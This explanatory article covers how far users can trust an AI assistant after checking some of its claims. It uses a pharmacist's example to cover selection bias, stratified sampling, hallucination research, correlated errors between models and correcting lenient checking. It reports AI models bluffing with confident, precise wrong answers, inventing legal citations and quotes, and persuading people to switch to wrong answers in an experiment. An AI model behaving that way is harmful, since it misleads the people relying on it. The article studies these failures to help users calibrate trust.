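# How much to trust an AI assistant after some of its claims have been checked

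## What it means to rely on an assistant to the right degree

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude answers questions on nearly any subject in ordinary prose. Regular users can check only a small part of what it tells them, and they have to decide how much of the rest to believe. That decision raises a statistical question about how much a few checks can show and a psychological question about what people conclude from them.

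A pharmacist checks twenty of an assistant's statements about medicines against the reference works she uses at work, and all twenty are right. That evening she asks the same assistant about a letter from her landlord, who wants to keep part of her deposit. How much reason do these checks give her to trust its next statement about medicines, and how much to trust what it says about her tenancy?

Her twenty successful checks give her some evidence about the assistant's twenty-first statement on medicines. An assistant that was often wrong about medicines would probably have made a mistake in the first twenty, so she can expect the next statement to be right, though less confidently if she happened to pick easy ones to check. She has less evidence about the deposit answer, because she has checked nothing about tenancies. Her twenty successes bear on it only if whatever made the assistant right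 about medicines also makes it right about tenancy law, and she can't find that out from her reference works. She would naturally feel reassured anyway, because the answer comes from the same program in the same tone.

### Claims, trust and reliance

A *claim* is a statement by the assistant that is either true or false and that someone could judge separately from the statements around it. A sentence often contains several claims. "Ibuprofen reduces inflammation and can raise blood pressure" makes two, and either could be right while the other was wrong. The *ground truth* is the correct answer as someone establishes it from outside the conversation with the assistant. The assistant's *track record* is the list of checked claims with a verdict on each, which in the pharmacist's case has twenty entries.

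A *domain* is a group of claims about one subject, such as medicines or tenancy law, within which she treats the assistant as about equally accurate. Where a domain begins and ends is partly her choice, and she can get it wrong. Medicines, for example, include both common painkillers and an infusion that only a few hospitals use, and an assistant may be much more accurate about one than the other.

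*Trust* is a user's belief about how likely the assistant is to be right. She could express it as a number, for instance that nine in ten of its claims about medicines are true. Psychologists often use the word more broadly. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could be harmed. In the review's account, this attitude rests on beliefs. The narrower definition suits a user who has the assistant's track record, because she can compare her beliefs with its success rate.

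The pharmacist *relies* on the assistant when she acts on its claim instead of on her own judgement or a check. Lee and See distinguish reliance from trust because other factors also affect whether people rely on a machine. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. The pharmacist may be nearly certain that the assistant has a newborn's dose right and still look it up, since a mistake could kill the child. She may also act on a claim about her rental deposit that she only half believes, because the landlord wants a reply tonight.

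*Over-reliance* is accepting a claim that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a claim that is right and better than the answer the user would have given alone. Lee and See discuss much the same failures under the older names misuse and disuse, and give examples of both. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. One instance of over-reliance does not prove that anybody decided badly, though. Someone who acts on a source that is right 99 times in 100 will eventually act on a wrong claim, and any fair measure of reliance has to allow for that.

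### Calibration, resolution and specificity

If trust is a belief about how often the assistant is right, that belief can be accurate or inaccurate, and Lee and See use three properties to describe how accurate it is.

*Calibration* is the match between a person's trust in an assistant and how often the assistant is right. If the pharmacist expects nine in ten of its claims about medicines to be true, and nine in ten are, her trust is well calibrated. If she expects 99 in 100, she overtrusts it. If she expects six in ten, she distrusts it, in Lee and See's sense of the word. The term also applies to any confidence the assistant states in its own claims. Claims marked "80 per cent sure" are well calibrated when about 80 per cent of them turn out true.

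*Resolution* is how much trust changes with real differences in reliability. Suppose she tries three assistants that are right about medicines 95, 80 and 60 per cent of the time, and she estimates their accuracy at 82, 80 and 78 per cent. She has ranked them correctly, and her average estimate is within two points of their average accuracy. But her estimates span only four points while the true figures span 35, so she will treat the worst assistant almost exactly as she treats the best.

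*Specificity* is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function rather than to the whole system. Someone who trusts the map on her phone for roads but not for shop opening hours has what Lee and See call functional specificity. They also describe temporal specificity, in which trust changes as the system does. If a company replaces the model behind its assistant, a user with high temporal specificity will treat earlier checks as evidence about the old model and will want new ones. The kind that matters for the pharmacist is functional specificity, with domains in place of functions.

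She can be well calibrated on average and still have no specificity. Suppose the assistant is right on 98 per cent of claims about medicines and 70 per cent of claims about tenancies (the figures are invented), and she collects fifty claims of each sort over a month. She does not distinguish between the two sorts, and believes the assistant is right 84 per cent of the time on both.

| Domain | Claims | True claims she expects | True claims she gets |
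|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 50 | 42 | 49 |
| Tenancy | 50 | 42 | 35 |
| Together | 100 | 84 | 84 |

Her estimate of the total in the bottom row is exactly right, but each row above it is off by seven. She is too suspicious about medicines, so she may spend an afternoon confirming doses that hardly needed it. She expects eight wrong claims about her tenancy, and there are fifteen. The two errors cancel in the total, but a dose that turns out to be right does not repair a bad letter to her landlord.

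The perfect total also depends on the mix of questions. In a month when the dispute over the deposit takes up most of her time, she might collect ten claims about medicines and ninety about tenancies. She would still expect 84 of them to be true, but only about 73 would be.

The twenty claims she checked were all correct, but she is in a worse position than this because they all came from the assistant's stronger domain. If she correctly concludes that it is right on 98 per cent of claims about medicines, then applies that figure to everything, she will expect one error in fifty claims about tenancies when there are fifteen. Further checks on medicines won't reveal the problem, because the figure is accurate for medicines.

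### Why a false claim can read as well as a true one

An assistant's answers are sometimes halting or vague in the domain where it is weaker, but the way these systems produce statements gives little reason to count on this.

An AI assistant runs on a language model, which its developers first train to predict the next word in a vast body of text. The model learns which words tend to follow others, and it picks up some facts this way. For example, so many texts put "Paris" after "the capital of France is" that the model does too. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument about where this works and where it fails. The model seldom gets grammar and spelling wrong, because their patterns recur everywhere, but it can't derive an obscure person's birthday from any pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays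 in the training text occur there exactly once, then, in the paper's simplified setting, a model with only this first training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The model can still write a false birthday in a fluent sentence, because the patterns that make it fluent don't depend on whether it has the fact.

Developers then train the model further, partly so that it will admit when it lacks an answer, and this reduces the errors. Kalai and his co-authors argue that the tests developers use to compare models work against this training. Most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that holds back. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the argument, compares this to students bluffing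 in an exam. Bluffs, it notes, are often oddly precise, such as "September 30" where an honest student would have written "sometime in autumn". In the paper's own example, a model was asked three times for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, but gave three different dates, all wrong. Although an exact date from a person is some sign of knowledge, a model can produce one without knowing the answer.

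The restraint that later training adds can also fail, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model. The model declined to answer by default, and a well-known name switched that default off. A name that was merely familiar could also switch it off, even when the model had no other information about the person, and the model would then produce something plausible but untrue. The same thing might happen with the title of a housing statute, though Anthropic's example concerned people.

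The pharmacist therefore has reason to expect the assistant's accuracy to vary both between domains and within them. Many textbooks and patient leaflets cover common medicines, while a local rule about deposits may appear in only a few places. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of models on concepts that do not exist, names healthcare and law as fields of particular concern because both have many rare and specialised terms and because people turn to a model in these fields when they lack expertise themselves. Even within medicine, then, her twenty checks may be weaker evidence about rare drugs than about common ones. An assistant that searches the web before answering can fill some of the gaps in the model's knowledge, but it still writes its answers in the same even prose.

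### Gell-Mann amnesia

Newspaper readers were in a similar position long before there were AI assistants. In the talk *Why Speculate?*, the novelist Crichton (2002) described a reader who opens the paper at an article on a subject he knows well, such as physics for the physicist Murray Gell-Mann or show business for Crichton himself. The reader sees that the journalist has understood nothing and may even have reversed cause and effect, as if wet streets caused rain. He is exasperated or amused, but then he turns to the foreign news and reads it as though the rest of the paper were more reliable than the article he has just finished.

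Crichton called this the Gell-Mann amnesia effect, and admitted that he used a famous name to make it sound more important. He also said at the start that he would offer no factual support for his claims. His story describes a habit many people will recognise in themselves, but it doesn't show how common the habit is.

A reader who finds a dreadful physics article in a newspaper should trust its foreign news somewhat less, by an amount that depends on how much the two pages have in common. They share editors and some standard of what is fit to print, and the article is evidence about those. But they have different reporters, and a paper without a competent science writer may have an excellent correspondent abroad. Michael Crichton's view that the reader should discount everything, as people do with a habitual liar, therefore seems too strong for a newspaper. He compared it to the courts'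 maxim *falsus in uno, falsus in omnibus* (untruthful in one part, untruthful in all).

The pharmacist's case runs the other way, because her checks came out well. Crichton's reader believes the next page in spite of the last one, and she is tempted to believe it because of the last one. The change in trust in one domain that experience in another causes is called *carry-over*. The reader shows none where some would be reasonable. The pharmacist, if she takes her twenty successes as a verdict on the assistant as a whole, shows a great deal where she may be entitled to little. (How far people really do this is a question for experiments on carry-over.)

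Neither of the two asks how much the part they can judge has in common with the part they can't. Both also end up trusting the assistant where they would be least likely to notice a mistake. The pharmacist would spot a tenfold overdose at a glance, but a wrong rule about deposits would look to her like any other.

To do better, she has to choose claims to check that are representative of the ones she won't check, find out whether each is true, and use the results to update the belief she held before the checks (her *prior*) to the one she should hold after them (her *posterior*). She then has to work out how far that belief applies to claims about her tenancy and to claims that nobody can check, and what a particular claim's stated confidence or sources add to it. After that, she can decide when to act on what the assistant tells her and record whether those decisions were good.

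## Choosing which claims to check

When the pharmacist looks up a claim in her reference books, she finds out whether that claim is right. How much she learns about the assistant's other claims depends on how she picked that one. If she tends to pick claims that the assistant gets right, it will seem more accurate than it is, an error that statisticians call *selection bias*. She can't fix this by checking more claims picked the same way, because she would only get a more precise figure for the same unrepresentative group.

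Suppose the assistant is more accurate about common facts on medicines than about rare ones. In this invented example, 70 per cent of its claims concern common facts, such as the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, and it gets 97 per cent of these right. The other 30 per cent concern rare facts, such as how far to reduce the dose of the antifungal flucytosine when a patient's kidneys are failing, and it gets 70 per cent of these right. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 97 + 0.3 × 70 = 88.9 per cent, so about one claim in nine is wrong.

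If she checks twenty claims and all of them are common facts, the chance that she finds no error is 0.97 to the power of twenty, or 54 per cent. She is more likely than not to see a perfect record, even though the assistant gets three rare facts in ten wrong. The chance would still be 54 per cent if the assistant were wrong about every rare medicine in the book, because she checked no claims about rare medicines.

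If she instead draws her twenty claims at random from everything the assistant has told her about medicines, the chance of a perfect record falls to 0.889 to the power of 20, or about 10 per cent. Twenty out of twenty would then be mildly surprising, and a reason to think the assistant is right more than 88.9 per cent of the time. The same perfect record can therefore be good evidence or very weak evidence, depending on how she chose the claims.

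### Why rare facts go wrong more often

Kalai and colleagues link errors to birthdays that appear only once in the training text, using an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the text mentions people's birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears only once. If one mention is removed at random, there is a one in five chance that the other 999 don't include that person. Similarly, there is about a one in five chance that the next birthday somebody asks about is missing from the text, provided people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them. If the birthday is missing, a model that answers anyway is guessing among 365 dates, so it will nearly always be wrong.

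The paper turns this into a bound. For facts without any pattern, it proves that after the first stage of training, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *m* is the number of wrong answers available, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the text. With birthdays, *m* is 364 and the second term is about half a percentage point. With 100 million examples, the third term is about one and a half points. If *s* is 20 per cent, the model must therefore be wrong at least 18 per cent of the time, minus *δ*, which tends to be small after this stage of training. The paper also describes a training method with an error rate of at most about 20 per cent, so the bound is close to the lowest error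 rate possible for any such model. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), had the same basic idea but left out questions and the option of answering "I don't know".

This formula gives the pharmacist more reason to check facts that people write down less often, but she can't use it to calculate the assistant's error rate. The bound doesn't cover a finished assistant, because it can decline to answer. Facts about medicines also have patterns that birthdays lack, since two drugs of the same class often share side effects.

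Tests of finished models support the same conclusion. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) compared 78 general questions, mostly trivia, with 64 niche ones, including 28 on clinical knowledge. Before scoring any answers, the team registered a prediction that every model would fail at least ten percentage points more often on the niche questions. They put each question to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), once in full and once with a key detail removed, and two of the team scored the replies. When the models gave an answer, it was wrong 57.4 per cent of the time on niche questions and 34.0 per cent on general ones. The gap was between 21 and 25 points in all five models.

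Rarity probably explains only part of that gap. More than half the niche questions came from TruthfulQA, a test designed to catch models repeating popular misconceptions, so some of these questions may concern very common claims. Fourteen questions also referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw. Without those questions, the error rates were 54.5 and 28.6 per cent, so the gap remained. The rates don't indicate how often the pharmacist's assistant will be wrong, because half the prompts lacked information that the models needed.

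Stronger models make many errors on obscure questions too. In their later article, Kalai and colleagues gave four leading models of late 2025 4,326 factual questions, such as which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. Judging by their scores, Gemini 3 Pro answered 28 per cent wrongly, Grok 4 answered 47 per cent wrongly, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30 per cent wrongly and declined about a third. Developers have released better models since, but the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that improvements tend to concentrate on facts that appear often. The pharmacist therefore can't assume that a new version will be as reliable on rare medicines as on common ones, even if it does better on both.

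### What web search changes

Web search should help most with rare facts, since the model is least likely to have learned those. But people also write fewer pages about rare things, so search narrows the gap but may not close it. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system that looks things up in Wikipedia before it answers questions about pictures. The system was right 74.3 per cent of the time when the subject's Wikipedia page had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41.2 per cent when the page had fewer than 100. In a sample of 1,200 failures, 26 per cent happened because the reference collection had nothing on the subject. In another 12 per cent the system failed to find material that was there, and in 8 per cent it found the right material and still gave a wrong answer. The open web covers far more than Wikipedia, so missing material should cause fewer failures for an ordinary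 assistant.

Search also brings in errors from sources that disagree. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) needed questions that chatbots with web search still get wrong. Newer models could answer most of the questions that earlier ones got wrong, so the team wrote five of their six themselves. One was which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but many pages give a more famous 2006 study of Asian elephants as the first. The chatbots went wrong because the better-known answer is false, even though the subject is well documented. When using an assistant with search, the pharmacist therefore has reason to look out for facts on which web pages conflict, such as a dose limit that differs between countries, as well as facts that few pages mention.

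### Four ways to choose

The easiest claims for her to check are those she can judge from memory. She can check twenty in a few minutes, which is a good way to weed out a bad assistant. One that was right on only 70 per cent of common facts would have less than one chance in a thousand of passing all twenty. But a pass is little evidence that the assistant is reliable on rare facts. She knows the maximum dose of paracetamol because she has met it often, and it recurs in the training text for much the same reason. The claims she can judge from memory are therefore mostly those the assistant is most likely to get right.

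Designers of tests for language models have a similar problem. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, point out that a test with fixed questions covers only the knowledge its designers thought to ask about. They instead asked models for everything they knew about subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia, then checked the statements against Wikipedia and other web pages. These sources supported 82.7 per cent of the statements from GPT-5 Nano, a small model, and 67.1 per cent of those from the much larger GPT-5.4. But GPT-5 Nano produced only 8.9 per cent of the facts in the reference material, while GPT-5.4 produced 26.4 per cent. A model can have a high success rate because it offers few facts, and this rate may not hold when a user presses it for details.

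She could instead check whatever looks suspicious. If her aim is to catch mistakes, this makes sense, because she will find more errors per check, provided her suspicions are better than chance. But the share of checked claims that prove right will understate the assistant's overall accuracy. She will also miss the errors that look fine, which are the ones she most needs to know about. She might, for example, be suspicious of hedges such as "I think" or "might". In the answers that Sadi and colleagues collected, the models hedged 24.7 per cent of the wrong ones and 11.1 per cent of the right ones. Suppose the same rates held for 1,000 of the assistant's claims about medicines, of which 111 are wrong. If she checked every hedged claim, she would look up about 126 and find 27 errors. About 78 per cent of the claims she checked would be right, compared with 88.9 per cent of all 1,000, and 84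 errors would remain among the claims she hadn't checked. A pharmacist's training may help her spot errors more reliably than this, but it probably helps least with the medicines she seldom sees.

Checking the claims that matter most is the best way to avoid harm. If a dose could injure a patient, the user should look it up however accurate the assistant has been so far, and she then no longer needs to estimate how likely that claim is to be right. But the results are a poor guide to the claims she hasn't checked. Dangerous drugs may be unusually well documented, in which case her checks will overstate the assistant's accuracy on other claims, or they may be specialised drugs on which it is weak, in which case her checks will understate it. She can't tell which without checking some unimportant claims as well.

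Only a random draw gives every claim a known chance of selection and keeps her knowledge and suspicions from biasing the result. She can copy the assistant's claims about medicines from the past month into a numbered list and have a random number generator pick twenty. She should number individual claims rather than whole answers. If she drew an answer first and then one claim from it, a claim in a two-claim answer would be ten times as likely to be picked as one in a twenty-claim answer. This matters because long answers may well contain more of the errors.

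She should also draw from what the assistant has told her, not from a list of all medicines, because the two can differ greatly. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that English Wikipedia has pages on nearly 41,000 rivers, but 81 of them attract a third of all the views. Almost any river drawn from the full list would be obscure. A draw from the whole formulary would likewise consist largely of drugs she never asks about.

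A random draw has drawbacks. Many of the twenty claims will be trivial, and some will be tedious to look up. If she replaces a tedious one with something easier, she brings back the bias she was trying to avoid. Even researchers find this bias hard to avoid. Braslavski and colleagues left out subjects with very short Wikipedia pages because they would have had nothing to check the models' answers against, and they acknowledge that this tilted their collection slightly towards popular subjects. The draw also covers only the claims on the list, so she can't use it to judge the assistant's claims about medicines next year if her questions change.

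### Checking some of each kind

With only twenty checks, a random draw can also miss most of what she is worried about. She would expect six rare facts, but about one time in nine she would get three or fewer. *Stratified sampling* prevents this. She sorts the claims into groups, draws at random within each group, and weights each group's result by its share of all the claims.

Sorting is much quicker than checking, because she only has to decide whether a claim concerns a common or a rare fact and not whether it is true. Suppose she finds that 70 per cent are common and 30 per cent rare, draws ten of each, and gets these results:

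| Kind of claim | Share of all claims | Checked | Right | Accuracy in checks | Share × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 70% | 10 | 10 | 100% | 70% |
| Rare | 30% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 21% |
| Together | 100% | 20 | 17 | 85% | 91% |

The simple count, 17 out of 20, is too low because half her checks went to rare facts, which make up only 30 per cent of the claims. Weighting for this gives 91 per cent, close to the true 88.9. With ten checks of each kind, her estimate would typically be off by about six percentage points, compared with seven for a simple random draw of twenty. The gain is small, but she also learns that the errors are all among the rare facts, which the overall figure doesn't show. She can keep using the assistant for common questions and look up the rest. A perfect record is also less likely than with a simple random draw, because half the checks go where the assistant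 is weak. This assistant would produce one only about 2 per cent of the time.

If her work changes, she can reuse the results without new checks. Suppose she moves to a hospital ward where 60 per cent of her questions concern rare facts. She can lower her estimate to 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70 = 82 per cent, as long as the new rare facts are about as hard as the old ones.

But she may not be sure which facts are rare. Rarity depends on how often a fact appears in the assistant's training text or on the web, which she can't see, and her own experience is a rough substitute. She may dispense a drug every day that is rarely written about, or never have stocked one that is often in the news. Even when researchers can measure rarity directly, different measures give different results. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested how well a model works out which person, place or thing a name refers to, and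 picked out the rarest 5 per cent in several ways, including by page views and by the number of facts in a database. On average, these groups had only 37 per cent of their members in common. Accuracy dropped on all of them, by between 15.4 and 39.9 per cent, so a tester who used only popularity to choose cases would have missed many of the difficult ones.

Sorting some claims into the wrong pile makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as she draws at random within each pile and weights the piles by their actual sizes. She can also add a third pile for claims that could hurt somebody, and check every one of them. If she weights this pile by its size too, she can protect her patients without biasing the estimate.

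### What people check

Few users are likely to pick which claims to check at random. Yazan and colleagues tracked what 199 people did when they could check a chatbot's answers in any way they liked. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions on subjects such as forests and plant diversity, with the order and choice of questions randomized. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for the other three. About half the participants had a chatbot with a neutral style, and the rest had a warm one that used many emojis. Participants could click a button to open a web search, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

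Most participants checked either everything or nothing. Eighty-two opened ordinary web pages (as opposed to other chatbots or AI summaries) on all six questions, 63 did so on none, and only 54 were in between. Participants were not measurably more likely to open such a page when the chatbot's answer was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open one. In the team's statistical model, the odds on a given question were about a fifteenth as high for a person one standard deviation above average in trust as for a person with average trust. The odds were only about half again as high when people thought the question was too hard for the chatbot.

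If trust does decide who checks, the people who trust a chatbot too much collect the least evidence that could correct them. The experiment doesn't quite establish that it does, because participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the six questions, when those who had checked might already have caught the chatbot in several errors. Some of the link may therefore exist because checking lowered trust. The sample was also unusual, since most of those who started the survey gave up on learning that they had to install the extension. People who know that somebody is tracking them may also check more than they would at home. In an earlier experiment on medical questions that the team cites, people with an AI to consult checked facts less than people without one.

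The participants' accounts fit poorly with the page records. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked only under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong, and 33 said they always checked. The records show fewer people choosing case by case and more checking every time, though some people could have checked selectively by consulting other chatbots, which the count of ordinary pages leaves out. How often people say they verify is therefore weak evidence of how often they do, and even weaker evidence of which claims they check.

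People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong, and they did slightly worse across all six questions. Those who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate than those who opened fewer.

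## Finding out whether a checked claim is true

Looking a claim up doesn't always settle it, because the source may be wrong or answer a slightly different question. A check by the pharmacist counts only if her source is independent of the assistant and addresses the exact claim, and if whoever reads it can judge what it means.

A source is independent if it wouldn't be wrong for the same reason as the assistant. Her reference books are independent because their editors work from clinical evidence, not from a chatbot's answers. A health website may not be. Its writer may have used an AI assistant, or her own assistant may have searched the web and taken its answer from that page. In that second case, checking the page would tell her whether the assistant had copied it correctly, but not whether the page was right.

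Details that are easy to skip often determine whether a source addresses the exact claim. A book that gives 4 grams a day as the maximum adult dose of paracetamol confirms that limit for adults in general, but not for a frail patient who weighs 42 kilograms and may need less. Similarly, a page on deposits in England can't show whether a claim about the deposit on a flat in Scotland is true.

The pharmacist can interpret a drug reference entry in seconds, but she might misread a housing statute because courts may have given an ordinary word such as "reasonable" a narrower meaning than she expects. Even with the right law in front of her, she is worse at judging claims about her tenancy than claims about medicines.

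Some claims will stay unsettled because the user's sources disagree or don't cover them. If she drops these claims, her record will over-represent well-documented facts, so she should keep them and count the total twice, first treating them all as wrong and then as right. With 17 claims right, one wrong and two unsettled, the number right is between 17 and 19 out of 20.

### Asking the assistant itself

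Asking the assistant whether it is sure is quicker, but the second answer comes from the same model, with the same gaps in what it has learned. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested how well models judge their own wrong answers to questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had produced which answer. All six accepted their own errors more often than other models' errors, even after the study adjusted for how often the models in general accepted each model's errors. A model may judge its own work poorly because it has the same blind spot both times, or because it favours answers in its own style.

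Asking a model the same question many times may not help much. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports that two large models flagged a small model's errors better than 100 of the small model's own answers did, though the team had not planned this analysis in advance.

Convincing reasons from an assistant can't establish that its answer is right, though asking for them feels more like a real check because the pharmacist can follow an argument and look for holes in it. In one of four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) picked a question that each participant had answered correctly and with near certainty, then had an AI adviser recommend the wrong answer. When the adviser only stated its answer, 17 per cent of participants switched to it, compared with 42 per cent when they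 could discuss the question with the adviser for up to five minutes. The researchers had told the models to persuade, which ordinary assistants aren't told to do, but the result shows that a model can give convincing reasons for a wrong answer.

Reasons are more useful to someone who already knows the subject. Across the four experiments, the team estimated that the AI advisers were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, by about one percentage point with people who were 50 per cent confident in their own answer and about 17 points with people who were 90 per cent confident. Nearly all of this advantage came from people whose own answer was right. The pharmacist may therefore spot a bad argument about a common painkiller, but is less likely to spot one about her deposit.

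### Asking a second assistant

A second assistant would be a much better check if its errors were unrelated to the first one's. Suppose the first assistant is wrong on 10 per cent of its claims, and the second, when asked whether each claim is true, gives the wrong verdict on 10 per cent of them. If the errors are unrelated, the second assistant will pass one in ten of the false claims, and 1.2 per cent of all the claims it passes will be false.

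Researchers use an *error correlation* to describe how far two models' errors coincide. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both models are wrong on exactly the same items. When both are wrong at rate *p* and the correlation is *φ*, the second assistant passes a share *p* + *φ*(1 − *p*) of the false claims. The table applies this formula to the example.

| Error correlation | Share of false claims that the second assistant passes | Share of passed claims that are false |
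|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 0.07 | 16% | 2.0% |
| 0.21 | 29% | 3.4% |
| 0.42 | 48% | 5.3% |

Measurements on leading models tend to fall towards the bottom of this table. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models pick the better of two answers and found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies. That is about the same as between models in Google's Gemini family, so switching companies gained nothing. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07, but the open-weight models were less accurate. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 across models from six companies, but it used only 41 questions, and the figure fell to 0.21 under a different scoring method. *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues) tested five popular assistants on 500 everyday calculations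 in October 2025 and found correlations of roughly 0.40 to 0.65. A company that makes online calculators ran that test and counted answers with rounding errors as wrong.

Models also tend to give the same wrong answer, so their agreement can be mistaken for confirmation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on the first set and 42 per cent on the second, compared with 33 and 13 per cent expected by chance. The more accurate the two models were, the more often their errors matched. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) also found more shared wrong answers than chance would produce, among 38 models on ten tests.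 This excess was about half as large for the pairs that wrote least alike, measured by how well their texts compressed together, as for the pairs that wrote most alike. A user might therefore do better to check a claim with an assistant that writes quite differently from the first, but she has no practical way to measure the difference.

Some of these figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary questions. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* found that most of the pattern in errors across models came from a shared preference for certain answer letters, and little of the pattern remained after the team rotated the options. The pharmacist's questions aren't multiple choice, so that preference wouldn't affect the answers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had three leading models judge whether other systems' work met a list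 of requirements. On average, their sets of errors overlapped by only 16 per cent for research tasks and 21 per cent for coding.

The best case for asking other models comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), which used four models from different families. All four agreed on an answer that was marked wrong for 6 of 198 hard science questions and none of 530 maths problems. In two of those six cases, the answer was right but the automatic marking had failed to recognise it. The four models won't have agreed on every question, so the rate among questions where they did agree must be somewhat higher than 6 in 198. The remaining errors had shared causes. For one reaction, all four named the right product but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from two companies were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared,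 though it had only 12 questions that both got wrong. The pharmacist therefore couldn't rule out a shared error because both assistants were confident.

Disagreement between two assistants is more informative than agreement. In the example with a correlation of 0.42, the second assistant would reject about 104 claims in 1,000, and half of those would be false, compared with one in nineteen of the claims it passed. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) recommends treating agreement between models as weak evidence and disagreement as a strong reason to look. Its team first noticed that their system had accepted a faulty translation when a second model, which they were trying out to save money, gave a different result. The pharmacist can use a second assistant to pick out claims to check in her reference books, but she shouldn't record a claim as right just because two assistants agree on it.

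### A citation that nobody has read

Assistants often attach references to their answers, but a referenced claim is not necessarily a checked one, because the reference may not exist. Scientific American describes a database of more than 1,400 cases in which courts have dealt with AI errors, including filings that cited invented precedents. One lawyer in Alabama promised a court that it wouldn't happen again, then cited non-existent cases at the end of his next sentence. Fortune (2026) reported that an AI tool had inserted a fabricated source into a paper by Maxim Topaz, who leads a Columbia University team that develops AI for healthcare. Topaz had missed the error until the journal noticed it.

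A quick search exposes an invented title, but it won't reveal that a real source doesn't support the claim. Quotations have the same problem, since a real person may never have said the words. Axios (2026), in *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, mentions a book about AI and reality in which the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotes. To check a cited claim, the pharmacist has to open the source, find the passage and compare it with what the assistant wrote. If the passage matches, she still has to ask whether the source is reliable. (How far a citation sways people who don't open it is a separate question, about judging single answers.)

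Opening every source takes time, and Axios notes that double-checking can use up the hours AI tools save. With limited time, she will learn more from checking ten claims properly than from glancing at the references for forty, because glancing can produce a wrong figure however many claims she covers.

### What a lenient checker does to the record

A checker in a hurry tends to pass too many claims, because she accepts evidence that only comes close to supporting them. Suppose 85 per cent of an assistant's claims are true, and she passes all of those but also 40 per cent of the false ones. She will then record 91 per cent of the claims as true (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.91), which puts the error rate at 9 per cent when it is actually 15.

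If she knows how lenient the checking was, she can undo this with the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let *s* be the share of true claims that the checker passes, and *f* the share of false ones. The share she observes is the true claims passed plus the false claims passed:

observed = *s* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

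Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

In the example, (0.91 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.51/0.60 = 0.85, which is correct. The formula also works for checkers who are too strict. If this checker also rejected 5 per cent of true claims, 86.75 per cent of claims would pass, and (0.8675 − 0.40)/(0.95 − 0.40) is again 0.85. If a checker passes true and false claims equally often, the formula can't be used, because *s* − *f* is zero and the verdicts carry no information.

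*f* is hard to find. The pharmacist could ask a colleague to alter the doses in ten true statements and mix them with unaltered ones, then count how many of the altered ones her usual check passes. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the assistant's own. It is better to take random samples of both the claims the checker passed and those it rejected, and look them all up properly. If the observed figure is 91 per cent, the corrected figure is about 89 per cent when *f* is 20 per cent, but about 78 per cent when *f* is 60 per cent.

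She also can't take *f* from somebody else's test of the same checker. Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers, and found that a marker overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it passed their wrong answers whenever it made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it rejected correct answers to questions it got wrong itself. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that leading models sometimes accepted fragmentary evidence as enough, which raises *f*, and sometimes demanded things nobody had asked for, which lowers *s*.

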